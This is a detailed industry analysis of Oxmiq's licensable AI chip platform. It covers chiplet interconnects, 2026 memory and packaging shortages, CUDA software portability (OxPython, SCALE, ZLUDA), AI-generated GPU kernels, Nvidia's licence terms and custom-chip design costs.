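Bunch of Wires (BoW), the simpler of the two, mainly specifies the physical connection, which is a large number of short parallel wires. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), which Intel, AMD, TSMC, Samsung and others launched in 2022, also covers how the chiplets format and check the data they exchange. A link with 64 wires in each direction, each carrying 32 billion bits a second, moves 256 gigabytes a second each way. A processor that needs terabytes a second uses many such links side by side.

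A customer may not have to choose one standard at the start. Blue Cheetah, a designer of link circuits, sells a product that engineers can configure for either, according to Peddie's *Tenstorrent has acquired Blue Cheetah*. But both ends of a link must use the same standard, and interchangeable chiplets also need compatible power, start-up, memory addresses and software. Tenstorrent, which bought Blue Cheetah, created the Open Chiplet Atlas to define the electrical, protocol and software interfaces together. The scheme had more than 50 partners in October 2025, according to Design & Reuse's *Tenstorrent Announces Open Chiplet Atlas™ Ecosystem* (2025).

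Tenstorrent told Peddie that it had spent $250 million to $300 million on chiplet research and development over three and a half years, at least four times everything Oxmiq has raised. The comparison is a bit unfair because Tenstorrent also designs chiplets to manufacture, but it suggests that Oxmiq will have to rely heavily on other companies' links and standards. Oxmiq also faces competition from TYLSemi, founded by former executives of the connectivity company Alphawave. TYLSemi launched publicly two weeks after Oxmiq's round with $43 million for an open chiplet platform for custom AI chips, as Chen (2026) reported in *TYLSemi exits stealth with US$43M to accelerate open chiplet platform*.

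Oxmiq lists silicon photonics as a later option for OxQuilt, once the technology is ready for production. Electrical links have to be short to keep their power down, which makes it awkward to connect distant chiplets in a large package. Moyer's *Lightelligence Connects Chiplets* describes an alternative in which chiplets sit on a base containing tiny channels for light, fed by separate lasers. Photonics could help with packages of dozens of chiplets, but it would be no use to the home assistant.

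### Choosing the memory and the process

HBM offers the most bandwidth of any DRAM because each stack connects to the processor through 1,000 or more data wires. An ordinary circuit board can't hold wires fine enough to fit that many, so HBM needs advanced packaging such as CoWoS. DDR5 (the standard memory in servers), LPDDR (for phones) and GDDR (for graphics cards) come as separate chips on a board. They deliver less bandwidth per chip but need no special packaging.

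The remaining choice is to rely on SRAM alone. Yuan and Long (2026) calculate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that a 400-gigabyte model would then need about 1,700 processors from the chip company Groq, each holding 230 megabytes.

A customer who gives up HBM's bandwidth for cheaper memory such as DDR5 now saves far less than in 2025, and part of the saving comes from avoiding HBM's packaging. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e cost over four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip then rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from about $4 to $24 a gigabyte. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At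 the low end, HBM4 would cost about the same as DDR5 did in September. The comparison is rough, since the average price across all DRAM was only about $15 a gigabyte in the third quarter.

The choice of manufacturing process involves a similar trade-off. A newer process fits more arithmetic into each square centimetre and uses less energy per operation, but its wafers cost more. Yuan and Long put the price of a wafer on the old 28-nanometre process at about a sixth of the price of one on a leading-edge process. SRAM and link circuits have shrunk much less than logic in recent generations, so it makes sense to put the compute chiplet on a new process and the memory and link chiplets on an older one. Being able to mix processes this way is probably the best technical argument for OxQuilt.

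### Shortages in late 2026

Customers can choose only parts that suppliers will sell. Global DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost entirely because of higher prices, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by TechRadar. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) cites TrendForce's forecast that ordinary DRAM contract prices will rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter and HBM prices will rise 15–20%.

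Switching to another type of memory doesn't avoid the shortage, because the same few manufacturers make every type and are moving capacity towards servers. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that phone memory is in tight supply, that suppliers are phasing out GDDR6, and that output of its successor, GDDR7, is limited because server memory has priority on the newest production lines.

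Supply could get worse in 2027. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said the leading makers' supply would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. That figure deserves some caution, because the sources are anonymous and a fall that large would be extraordinary after a quarter in which shipments rose slightly. TrendForce's price forecast for 2027 is milder, with quarterly ranges that add up to a rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

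TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Even a free licence for the compute core would not reduce this cost.

Advanced packaging is scarce too. Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's newest processes and packaging lines, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though TSMC hasn't confirmed it. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that customers were still raising their orders as the company expanded, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

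More packaging capacity is coming. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month, but the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Intel's EMIB, which joins chiplets with small silicon bridges set into the package, is a possible alternative to CoWoS. A small company with a new chip is likely to be near the back of the queue at TSMC, so a design that could use either CoWoS or EMIB would be useful. Oxmiq hasn't announced that OxQuilt comes with reserved capacity at any supplier.

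### Can a chip do without the scarce parts?

Yuan and Long's July 2026 paper is a useful test because it examines a chip made without HBM, CoWoS or a leading-edge process. The chip, the HTX-301 from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, uses a 28-nanometre process and DDR5 memory. Skymizer designed it for decoding, the stage in which a language model generates its answer.

The test model is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The hardware must store all the weights, about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but does fairly little arithmetic per token. That favours a chip with a lot of memory and modest computing power. One Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, has about 34 times the arithmetic capacity of an eight-chip HTX-301 card but only 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the card's 512.

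The paper spreads the purchase price over two years of continuous use and adds electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. It assumes about $1,000 per HTX-301 chip and $20 per gigabyte of DDR5.

| System | Users at once | Purchase price | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip card | 1 | $19,000 | $20 |
| Server with four four-chip cards | 2 | $28,000 | $12 |
| Eight of those servers | 16 | $224,000 | $12 |
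| Eight H100 GPUs | 16 | $350,000 | $21 |
| Cluster of 96 H100 GPUs | Thousands | About $4.2 million | $0.26 |

The HTX-301 costs much less to start with. A company with one or two users could run a very large model for $19,000 or $28,000 instead of $350,000. At scale, the GPU cluster produces tokens for about a forty-sixth of the HTX-301's price, because it can batch thousands of users and make fuller use of its arithmetic units.

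The figures in the middle of the table are less certain, because the HTX-301's specifications and parts prices came from Skymizer and the paper reports no independent speed test. Four cards at $7,000 each come to $28,000, which seems to leave nothing for the server. Adding $8,000 for a server and pricing the memory at $24 a gigabyte would raise the cost from $12 to about $16 per million tokens, still below $21.

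The $21 figure, which is for 16 users at 17 tokens a second each, also depends on how fast the answers have to be. With 100 users at 6 tokens a second, the same GPUs cost $9.41 per million tokens, less than the HTX-301. Yuan and Long dismiss that speed as slower than reading, but 6 tokens a second is roughly 270 words a minute, about as fast as most adults read, and an agent working in the background may not need to go faster.

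The paper's conclusion about supply looks weaker than its conclusion about entry cost. Yuan and Long argue that the HTX-301 competes for none of the inputs that AI has made scarce. Yet DDR5 memory makes up more than half the parts cost of the eight-chip card. At the contract prices TechRadar reported, the card's 512 gigabytes would have cost about $2,200 in October 2025 and $12,300 in September 2026. In the same month as the paper, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging firms and foundries with mature processes were also raising prices as shortages spread.

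So a design without HBM or CoWoS can compete for customers that have few users and can tolerate modest speed. This supports Oxmiq's view that different buyers need different configurations. It only weakly supports the idea that configuration tools free buyers from supply constraints, because the alternatives to HBM and CoWoS are scarce too.

### What it takes to change factories

The claim that OxQuilt adapts to any supply chain is most convincing for the logical design. If OxCore is a soft core, a customer can take it to TSMC, Samsung or Intel, but that is true of any soft core.

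Everything closer to the silicon is harder to move.

| Part of a compute chiplet | What the customer does for a new foundry |
|---|---|
| Logical description | Keeps nearly all of it |
| SRAM blocks | Generates them again with the new foundry's tools and rechecks the timing |
| Layout | Redoes it |
| Memory interface | Designs or licenses a version for the new process |
| Link circuits | Designs or licenses a version for the new process |
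| Package | Redesigns it if the spacing of the connections or the packaging method changes |
| Masks and tests | Pays for them again |

Memory interfaces and link circuits are the hardest parts to move between factories because they are partly analog. They depend on exact voltages and on how transistors behave in a particular process, so software can't simply translate them. Blue Cheetah specialises in producing such circuits quickly and supports two factory processes, according to Byrne's article. Alphawave built a UCIe link for TSMC's 3-nanometre process and CoWoS packaging, according to TechPowerUp. A customer who wanted to move a chip with that link to Samsung would need a different version of the link. OxQuilt's tools could help plan the change, but somebody would still have to supply and test the circuits.

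Peddie suggests that OxQuilt could serve very different customers from the same design "without re-spin costs", meaning the costs of revising a chip and manufacturing it again. That is plausible when a customer combines existing chiplets. For example, a company could keep its compute chiplet and replace an HBM module with an LPDDR one. It would have to design a new package, but it wouldn't have to tape out the compute chiplet again. If no suitable LPDDR module exists for the chosen link standard, somebody has to design and tape one out first.

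Near-memory compute also makes this flexibility harder to offer. Memory is easiest to swap when it sits on its own chiplet behind a standard link, but that puts it further from the compute units. Stacking OxCores directly on memory shortens the distance, but the connections on the two dies then have to line up exactly, so changing memory supplier could mean a new layout for the compute die. Oxmiq promotes both benefits but hasn't explained how much of one a customer gives up to get the other.

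## Can software written for Nvidia's chips run on it unchanged?

A company that builds a chip around OxCore will want to run existing AI programs, most of which were written for Nvidia GPUs. Oxmiq intends its OxPython software to run them with no changes to the code. This is realistic for a standard language model written in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models. Programs that contain hand-written CUDA code are much harder to move. Oxmiq has demonstrated OxPython on another company's chips but appears not to have published a speed measurement for either kind of program.

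### The layers between a program and a GPU

CUDA is a stack of several layers, as the cloud computing company Modal and the competing platform maker Modular (2025) explain. People often talk about it as if it were one product.

| Layer | What it does | Example on an Nvidia system |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Describes the model and the task, usually in Python | A chatbot's inference script |
| Framework | Offers ready-made operations and finds the code for each | PyTorch |
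| Libraries | Supply tuned kernels for common operations | cuBLAS for matrices, cuDNN for neural networks |
| Kernels | Carry out one operation each on the GPU | A matrix multiplication |
| Compiler | Turns a kernel's source code into GPU instructions | nvcc |
| Runtime and driver | Reserve memory, load kernels and start them | CUDA runtime, Nvidia driver |

Suppose a program multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, w. In PyTorch the developer writes `y = x @ w`, and the layers handle it as follows.

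1. Python passes x and w to PyTorch's multiplication function.
2. PyTorch checks that their sizes match and reads a label that records which device holds them. For an Nvidia GPU the label is "cuda".
3. The label directs PyTorch to its Nvidia code, which calls cuBLAS.
4. cuBLAS contains many matrix kernels that Nvidia compiled in advance. It picks one that suits the sizes, the number format and the GPU model.
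5. The runtime and driver put the kernel in the GPU's queue, along with the memory addresses of x, w and y.
6. The GPU runs the kernel. Python has meanwhile moved on to the next line, and it waits only when the program needs to read y.

The developer's line specifies a multiplication but not how to do it, so another chip company can replace everything from step 3 onwards without changing the program. PyTorch reserves a slot called PrivateUse1 for outside hardware. IBM's Torch-Spyre uses it to connect PyTorch to the company's Spyre AI chip, which already runs IBM's Granite 3.3 8B model in production. Google's TPU chips now connect through the same slot, as RK explains in *TorchTPU-Lens* (2026).

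The work is large but finite. When the PyTorch project released version 2.0, it said that PyTorch had more than 2,000 operations, which its compiler could reduce to about 250 basic ones.

### Where OxPython fits in

A program for IBM's chip still has to name the chip, with the instruction `model.to("spyre")`. Programs written for Nvidia contain "cuda" instead, often in many places and in libraries that the developer didn't write. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts commands from PyTorch's torch.cuda module and runs them on AMD GPUs. Koduri therefore overstated the problem when he complained to EE Times, according to the extracts that marees reproduced, that many models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, need torch.cuda and so run only on Nvidia hardware.

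OxPython probably works in a similar way, though Oxmiq hasn't published the mechanism. Tom's Hardware describes it as a compatibility layer that translates CUDA-centred work into calls to Oxmiq's own runtime, and Koduri said that models and libraries above it need no changes. It would therefore take over at about step 2 or 3 of the multiplication.

Oxmiq's promise has also become broader. In August 2025, the company promised only that Python-based CUDA applications for AI would run without modification or recompilation. In July 2026, it promised to run "existing CUDA® and PyTorch® code" on OxCore. Read literally, the newer wording includes programs written entirely in CUDA's version of C++, with no Python. This may just be loose marketing, but a prospective licensee should ask which version Oxmiq means.

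### Scheduling work across mixed hardware

OxCapsule determines where a program runs. Tom's Hardware describes it as a runtime and scheduler that packs each application into a "heterogeneous container", a self-contained environment that can move between CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. Oxmiq started with Endgame, a technology licensed from Intel for sharing GPUs over a network. Koduri said Oxmiq kept the know-how for finding GPUs on a network, checking how busy they are and scheduling work on them, but rethought the rest because Endgame was built for games.

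A scheduler like this is useful when chips differ in price and speed. For example, one chip might produce 100 tokens a second for $2 an hour and another 60 for $1 an hour. A million tokens would cost $5.56 on the first and $4.63 on the second, so the scheduler should send live conversations to the faster chip and overnight jobs to the cheaper one. In August 2025 this routing was still on OxCapsule's roadmap, and the product mainly gave developers, including Oxmiq's own 25 engineers, easy access to different machines. Peddie describes routing by cost and speed as a current OxCapsule feature, but Oxmiq hasn't published any results from it.

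OxFactory, the data-centre version, would also handle hardware and network failures, according to Peddie. If each GPU fails once in five years on average, a site with 10,000 of them has five or six failures a day, and software has to move the affected work elsewhere. Moving work between different types of chip is harder, because each type may lay out a conversation's stored KV cache differently. The scheduler would then have to convert the cache or process the whole conversation again.

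### Why a hand-written kernel is harder

Developers write their own kernels when the libraries lack what they need or are too slow. They often do this to combine several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results stay on the chip. PyTorch can call such a kernel by name but has no description of what the kernel calculates, so at step 3 there is no standard operation for another company's library to replace.

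OxPython could compile the kernel's source code for the new chip, translate the compiled Nvidia version, or recognise the kernel and substitute one that Oxmiq wrote. Substitution works well for popular kernels, such as those that speed up a language model's attention calculation, but it can't handle a kernel that a company wrote for itself.

Code written for Nvidia's chips can rely on assumptions about their hardware that cause errors when it is compiled or translated for another GPU. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while some AMD GPUs use groups of 64. CUDA has an instruction called a ballot, which collects a yes or no from every thread in a group and returns one bit per thread. Suppose a kernel uses a ballot to count matches and stores the result in a 32-bit number. On a GPU with groups of 64, the bits from the last 32 threads are lost. If 5 of the first 32 threads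 and 9 of the others find a match, the kernel counts 5 instead of 14, without an error message.

Spectral Compute's *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms* (2026) lists other obstacles. The London start-up makes SCALE, a compiler that builds CUDA programs for AMD GPUs. Its engineers often find Nvidia assembly code, which controls the hardware directly, embedded in CUDA programs. They also have to copy the quirks of Nvidia's own compiler, nvcc, because CUDA has no formal specification. Whatever nvcc accepts becomes the standard, including some code that is plainly wrong.

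All of these problems arise when moving software between two fairly similar kinds of GPU. A Tenstorrent chip differs more from Nvidia's GPUs because its cores don't run threads in groups, and programmers normally write separate code to move data and to calculate. CUDA software should be easier to adapt to OxCore, whose GPU engine follows the same thread model as CUDA.

### Running, matching and keeping up

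"Compatible" can mean that a program runs, that it gives the same results, or that it runs fast enough to be worth using.

Two results can count as the same without matching to the last digit. Computers round after each step, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two correct matrix kernels can add products in different orders, so testers normally check that their results agree within a small tolerance.

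Software that works on a new chip can still run slowly. Developers who moved from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs found that a program could freeze for about twenty seconds in the middle of an answer, according to RK. Each new token made the text longer, and the compiler built a new version of the program for each new length. Padding the text to multiples of 128 tokens largely avoids this, since a conversation that grows to 1,024 tokens then needs 8 versions instead of as many as 1,024. But developers have to know to do this, and they must either change their code or use a serving program that pads the text automatically.

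| Level | Convincing evidence | What Oxmiq has made public |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | A list of unmodified programs that finish | Live demonstrations on other companies' hardware |
| The results match | Comparisons with Nvidia's output across many models | The word "validated", with no list of tests |
| It runs fast | Tokens per second beside Nvidia's or the chip's own software | Nothing |

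Oxmiq therefore has reasonable evidence for the first level, at least for the programs it chose to demonstrate. The second is plausible, because Oxmiq probably wouldn't have demonstrated programs that produced nonsense, but there is no public evidence for the third.

The evidence also concerns other companies' chips. The July release doesn't describe a demonstration of OxPython running on OxCore, the combination a licensee would buy.

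### OxPython on Tenstorrent's chips

OxPython was due on Tenstorrent's Wormhole and Blackhole processors by late 2025, according to TechIntelPro. By July 2026, Oxmiq had demonstrated it on Tenstorrent platforms, according to Peddie, who calls this the software's first external validation. The hardware belonged to another company, but the demonstration was not an independent test because Tenstorrent's chief executive sits on Oxmiq's board.

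There appears to be no public benchmark of OxPython on Tenstorrent hardware. There is also no public list of the models it ran, and no indication of whether those models included hand-written kernels.

Tenstorrent publishes speeds for models running on its own software, so Oxmiq could easily run the same models through OxPython and report the difference. With 32 users at once, the language model Qwen 2.5 72B produced 15.4 tokens a second per user on a Wormhole workstation, against Tenstorrent's target of 20. A smaller Qwen model reached 22.1 against a target of 30. The speech model Whisper produced 105 tokens a second against a target of 45.

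Tenstorrent's customers also have several free ways to run models without OxPython. Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent's Galaxy Blackhole* reports that 90% of Hugging Face models run on Tenstorrent's open-source software. vLLM's *Serving LLMs on Tenstorrent Hardware* (2026) describes a plug-in that connects the chips to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The plug-in's developers had to work around several assumptions about GPUs built into vLLM. Tenstorrent's page on *Booth* lists an open-source, community-built compiler that turns CUDA source code into code for Tenstorrent's chips.

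OxPython could still be more convenient than any of these, especially for a developer who wants to run the same program unchanged on chips from several companies. But Oxmiq would have to sell it in competition with free software, and a speed comparison would help its case.

### Other ways to move CUDA code

The established method is AMD's HIP, a programming language that closely resembles CUDA. *CASS* (2025) explains that a tool called HIPIFY converts CUDA source code by replacing CUDA names with HIP names, so that `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, becomes `hipMalloc`. But Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming*, point out that HIP doesn't accept embedded Nvidia assembly, so programmers have to remove it by hand. They often end up maintaining separate versions for AMD and Nvidia.

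SCALE compiles the original CUDA code directly for AMD GPUs, so no second version is needed. Pavlidakis and colleagues, who work for Spectral Compute, reported that in March 2025 it covered 60% of CUDA's programming interface, which was enough for 13 applications. By April 2026 the company reported that SCALE covered 90% of the runtime interface and 70% of the lower-level driver interface. It listed 15 projects that SCALE could run on AMD GPUs, only seven of which had a working HIP version.

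In May 2026, Spectral Compute ran speed tests using 14 programs from Rodinia, a long-established set of small scientific programs. It compiled each for AMD's MI300X with both SCALE and HIP. The SCALE versions were 6.19 times as fast as the HIP versions on average, and 10 of the 14 were faster. On Nvidia's B300, the SCALE versions ran at 98% of the speed of versions compiled with nvcc, Nvidia's own compiler.

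The 98% is probably the more informative number. One AMD program ran 33.8 times as fast with SCALE as with HIP, and if the average is a simple mean, removing that program lowers it from 6.19 to about 4.1. A gap that large is more likely due to a serious problem in the HIP version than to SCALE's compiler being that much better. The company also tested its own product, and the programs it used are quite unlike language models. Still, the results are good evidence that recompiled CUDA code doesn't have to be slow.

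SCALE's history also suggests that this work takes years. Spectral Compute has existed since 2018 and has about 30 employees, but in July 2026 it was still planning support for PyTorch, according to TechSpot. Oxmiq has about 45 people for both hardware and software. It can save a lot of effort by starting from PyTorch and supporting only AI programs, but to run all existing CUDA code, it would have to do much of the same work as Spectral Compute.

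ZLUDA runs programs already compiled for Nvidia's chips on AMD GPUs. It intercepts their calls to CUDA and translates their Nvidia instructions, so it doesn't need the source code. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* revealed in 2024 that AMD had funded ZLUDA for two years. Interception can be fragile because, as Pavlidakis and colleagues note, such tools rely on an undocumented table of functions inside CUDA, which Nvidia could change at any time. TechSpot adds that working on compiled programs can reduce speed.

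Developers can also avoid the problem by writing new kernels in a portable language, though this doesn't port existing CUDA kernels. In Triton, the best-known such language, they describe operations on whole blocks of numbers and the compiler divides the work among threads, which removes most assumptions about groups of 32. Portable code isn't automatically fast on every chip, however, and developers often test it only on Nvidia's. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* reports faster inference with Helion, a newer language of this type, but the tests used only Nvidia's H100 and B200.

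### AI models that write kernels

If AI models could rewrite any kernel for any chip, a compatibility layer would matter much less. Tenstorrent claimed in May 2026 that AI and its TT-Lang programming language could convert CUDA kernels in seconds, and that any software moat in the industry had been "completely demolished". But studies from 2026 found that models often produced kernels that were incorrect, ran poorly, or both.

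*KernelBenchX* (2026) tested five AI methods of writing kernels on six Nvidia GPUs, from gaming cards to data-centre processors. It checked whether each kernel compiled and gave correct results, then compared the correct ones with PyTorch on the same machine. With one method, KernelAgent, 64.2% of kernels compiled but only 10.8% were correct, so about five in six of those that compiled gave wrong answers. The best method, GEAK, got 30.7% of kernels right.

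Specialised training gave much better results on a different test. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) presents CUDAPERF, a fairly small model with 14 billion weights. Its developers trained it by trial and error, rewarding kernels that were well structured and fast. They then asked it to write CUDA versions of PyTorch operations from the KernelBench benchmark. It passed all the tests for 83% of the operations, with an average speedup of 4.5 times. This average is a geometric mean, which keeps a few huge gains from dominating the result.

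The two percentages aren't comparable because they come from different tasks and methods. Both also predate the AI models released in the autumn of 2026, so success rates have probably risen since. Reported speedups also need checking. *CUDA Agent* (2026) cites a developer who re-ran a kernel from an earlier project, reportedly 150 times faster, and found it was 3 times slower.

AI models would have a harder time writing kernels for OxCore than for an Nvidia GPU. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) found that models made poor use of special hardware features even when they had the documentation, especially on the newest chips. Some of their best results came from calling Nvidia's libraries instead of writing a kernel. A new architecture has no mature library to call and little public code to learn from. The same study found that models wrote correct kernels more often in Triton than in CUDA, so a good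 Triton compiler for OxCore might be one of the most useful things Oxmiq could build.

### What Nvidia's licence forbids

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit has two terms that affect running CUDA software on other companies' chips. One permits developers to use the toolkit only for applications that run on systems with Nvidia GPUs. The other forbids them to decompile or otherwise reverse-engineer the toolkit's output to translate it for another company's hardware. The second term has been in the online licence since 2021, but it attracted wide attention only in March 2024, when developers noticed it in the files the toolkit installs. Nvidia revises the licence with new versions, so a licensee would need to check the current text.

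The ban on translation covers only "output", meaning the compiled code that Nvidia's tools produce, so it is aimed at tools like ZLUDA. Source code that a developer wrote isn't Nvidia's output, so converting it with HIPIFY or compiling it with SCALE seems to fall outside the ban, as long as nobody uses Nvidia's toolkit along the way. The licence is also a contract, so it mainly binds those who accept it.

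EU law further limits the licence terms, because a contract can't remove a lawful user's right to decompile software where this is indispensable for making another program work with it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Google's copying of part of Java's programming interface was fair use. That ruling helps companies that recreate CUDA's interface, but it concerned copyright, not breach of a licence. No court appears to have ruled on Nvidia's translation clause.

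In practice, the clause hasn't been the main obstacle. ZLUDA's developer had to rewrite much of the project's code because AMD, its former sponsor, withdrew permission to use it. Spectral Compute even joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups in June 2026, according to TechSpot.

Oxmiq's legal risk depends on how OxPython works. If it redirects PyTorch operations to Oxmiq's own kernels, the ban on translation hardly matters. However, many Python packages contain kernels compiled with nvcc, and Oxmiq promised in 2025 that programs would run without recompilation. If OxPython translates those compiled kernels, it does what the clause forbids. Replacing them with Oxmiq's own kernels would be legally safer but take more work.

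### Is Nvidia's software advantage shrinking?

SemiAnalysis once forecast that PyTorch and Triton would replace CUDA as the default software for machine learning. This has partly happened. Most developers of AI models now write PyTorch and never use CUDA directly, and the connections to Google's, IBM's and Tenstorrent's chips let a standard model run on those too. AI-written kernels could do the same for less standard programs.

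This trend helps OxCore more than OxPython. If programs become portable without a compatibility layer, a company can choose an unfamiliar chip with less risk, but it has less reason to pay for such a layer. AI-written kernels don't necessarily hurt Nvidia. *KernelBenchX* used only Nvidia GPUs, and CUDAPERF writes CUDA, so better tools of this kind also make code run faster on Nvidia's own chips.

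The case for Nvidia is that a program that runs on a rival's chip may still have bugs or run more slowly there. SemiAnalysis delayed its December 2024 comparison of AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200 by months while it found bugs in AMD's software and worked with AMD to fix them. In a more recent AIMultiple test with 512 users sending requests at once, the H100 produced 67% more output than the MI300X, even though the MI300X has more memory, higher bandwidth and more computing power on paper. AIMultiple attributes the gap to the maturity of Nvidia's software.

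That explanation is probably broadly right, but the exact figure is doubtful. In the same test, the H200 led the MI300X by only 37%. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it should do at least as well as the H100. Its smaller lead suggests that how the testers set up each system affected the results.

A gap of that size can cancel out the savings from a cheaper chip. Suppose a custom chip costs half as much as an Nvidia GPU with the same rated speed. If its software lets it produce 60% as many tokens as the Nvidia GPU, its hardware cost per token is 17% lower. At 45%, the cost is 11% higher. A speed test of OxPython would therefore be more useful to a buyer than another demonstration that it runs.

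Nvidia also has an advantage in daily operations. Peddie points out that monitoring tools, model-serving software and the routines of data-centre staff are all built around Nvidia hardware, so a rack of other chips can stand idle while engineers get the software working. Buyers also want stable drivers, security updates and a supplier that will still exist in five years. Nvidia spreads the cost of that work over millions of GPUs. A licensee with 10,000 chips would have to share that cost with Oxmiq and any other licensees.

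## How much of a custom chip's cost could a licence remove?

An OxCore licence might cut the development cost of a large custom AI chip by about 40%, mostly by saving on software. The customer would still have to spend well over $100 million, hire a design team and get the chip manufactured. This is a rough estimate because Oxmiq hasn't published its fees and chip companies rarely publish their design costs.

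Koduri's starting point is that a cutting-edge AI chip takes several years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to SiliconANGLE. The Standard's *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers* puts the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly $500 million. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* gives up to $500 million for a single version, and says supporting software and hardware could double that. Both $500 million figures come from unnamed people in the industry, possibly the same ones.

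### What the published estimates assume

The consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS) produces some of the most widely quoted estimates of chip design costs. It estimates that a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That leaves about $257 million for everything else.

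Chips made on older processes cost less to design. VBsemi, a component supplier, lists design costs of $249 million at 7 nanometres, $449 million at 5, $581 million at 3 and $724 million at 2. The last figure is almost identical to IBS's, so the whole list probably comes from IBS.

Shilov's main objection is that IBS assumes a company that has no existing designs and develops everything from scratch without AI-based design tools. Hardly any company is in that position. Start-ups license whatever they can and design only the parts that set their chip apart, while large companies reuse blocks and code from earlier chips. Shilov adds that large companies may still spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a platform, which usually covers several chips.

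In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* rejected a similar chart of design costs outright. SemiAnalysis had worked with several start-ups that made chips on TSMC's 7-nanometre process for $50 million to $75 million each, including software, design and tape-out. This is between a fifth and a third of the figure on VBsemi's list.

Estimates for new processes also tend to fall later. IBS put the cost of a 5-nanometre chip at $542.2 million in 2018, according to ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier. That is 21% more than the figure on VBsemi's list. ALLPCB also describes larger cuts to earlier estimates, from about $310 million to $106 million for the 16/14-nanometre generation and from about $85 million to $51 million for 28 nanometres. Sperling (2014), in *How Much Will That Chip Cost?*, had already reported that companies were containing development costs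 much better than the first reports had suggested.

Koduri's "hundreds of millions" is therefore reasonable for a large chip on a recent process, designed by a company that also develops its own software, but too high for a modest chip on an older process. If such a chip costs $75 million, a licence from Oxmiq can't save $125 million on it.

### Where the money goes

The table divides an assumed $300 million budget for a chip whose owner designs the compute core. Software and verification get roughly the same shares as in IBS's estimate, 43% and 21%. The other figures, including everything in the "with a licence" column, are assumptions.

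| Item | In-house core ($ million) | With a licence ($ million) | Effect of the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 10 | 5 | Reduces it, since the customer still plans the whole chip |
| Logic design | 25 | 10 | Removes the core, leaves the other blocks |
| Verification | 65 | 30 | Reduces it |
| Bought-in IP | 10 | 20 | Raises it by Oxmiq's upfront fee |
| Physical design | 20 | 20 | Leaves it untouched |
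| Masks | 30 | 30 | Leaves them untouched |
| Packaging and testing | 10 | 10 | Leaves them untouched |
| Software | 130 | 50 | Reduces it |
| Total | 300 | 175 | Saves 125, or 42% |

Software accounts for $80 million of the $125 million saving. A company with a new core needs a compiler, drivers, a library of fast kernels and a connection to PyTorch, and Oxmiq would supply much of this. The customer would still have to write firmware for its own chip, connect the chip to model-serving software, and tune its most important models. The saving depends on OxPython running quickly on OxCore, and Oxmiq has published no evidence that it does.

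Verification is the next largest saving. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that it takes up to 70% of a chip project's total effort. Its share of IBS's estimate is lower, partly because that estimate includes so much software, and rises to 37% when software is excluded.

Wong and colleagues explain that about 90% of the test cases take little time, but the last 10% can take weeks of specially written tests for rare combinations of events. If Oxmiq does this work properly once, every licensee benefits, though each still has to test its whole chip.

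The first licensee would probably save less than the table suggests. A company that licenses an established Arm core gets a design that other companies have already manufactured in huge numbers. OxCore has run only on an FPGA, so its first customer would be sensible to repeat some of Oxmiq's tests, and would be the first to encounter any faults that appear only in silicon.

The saving in logic design looks small because chip companies already buy or reuse most of their logic. Wong and colleagues say only about 20% to 30% of the logic code in a typical modern chip is custom work. Their example is a controller for PCIe, a standard connection between chips. Licensing one costs a fraction of what a company would spend on a dedicated team to design it from scratch. Oxmiq is applying the same reasoning to the compute core.

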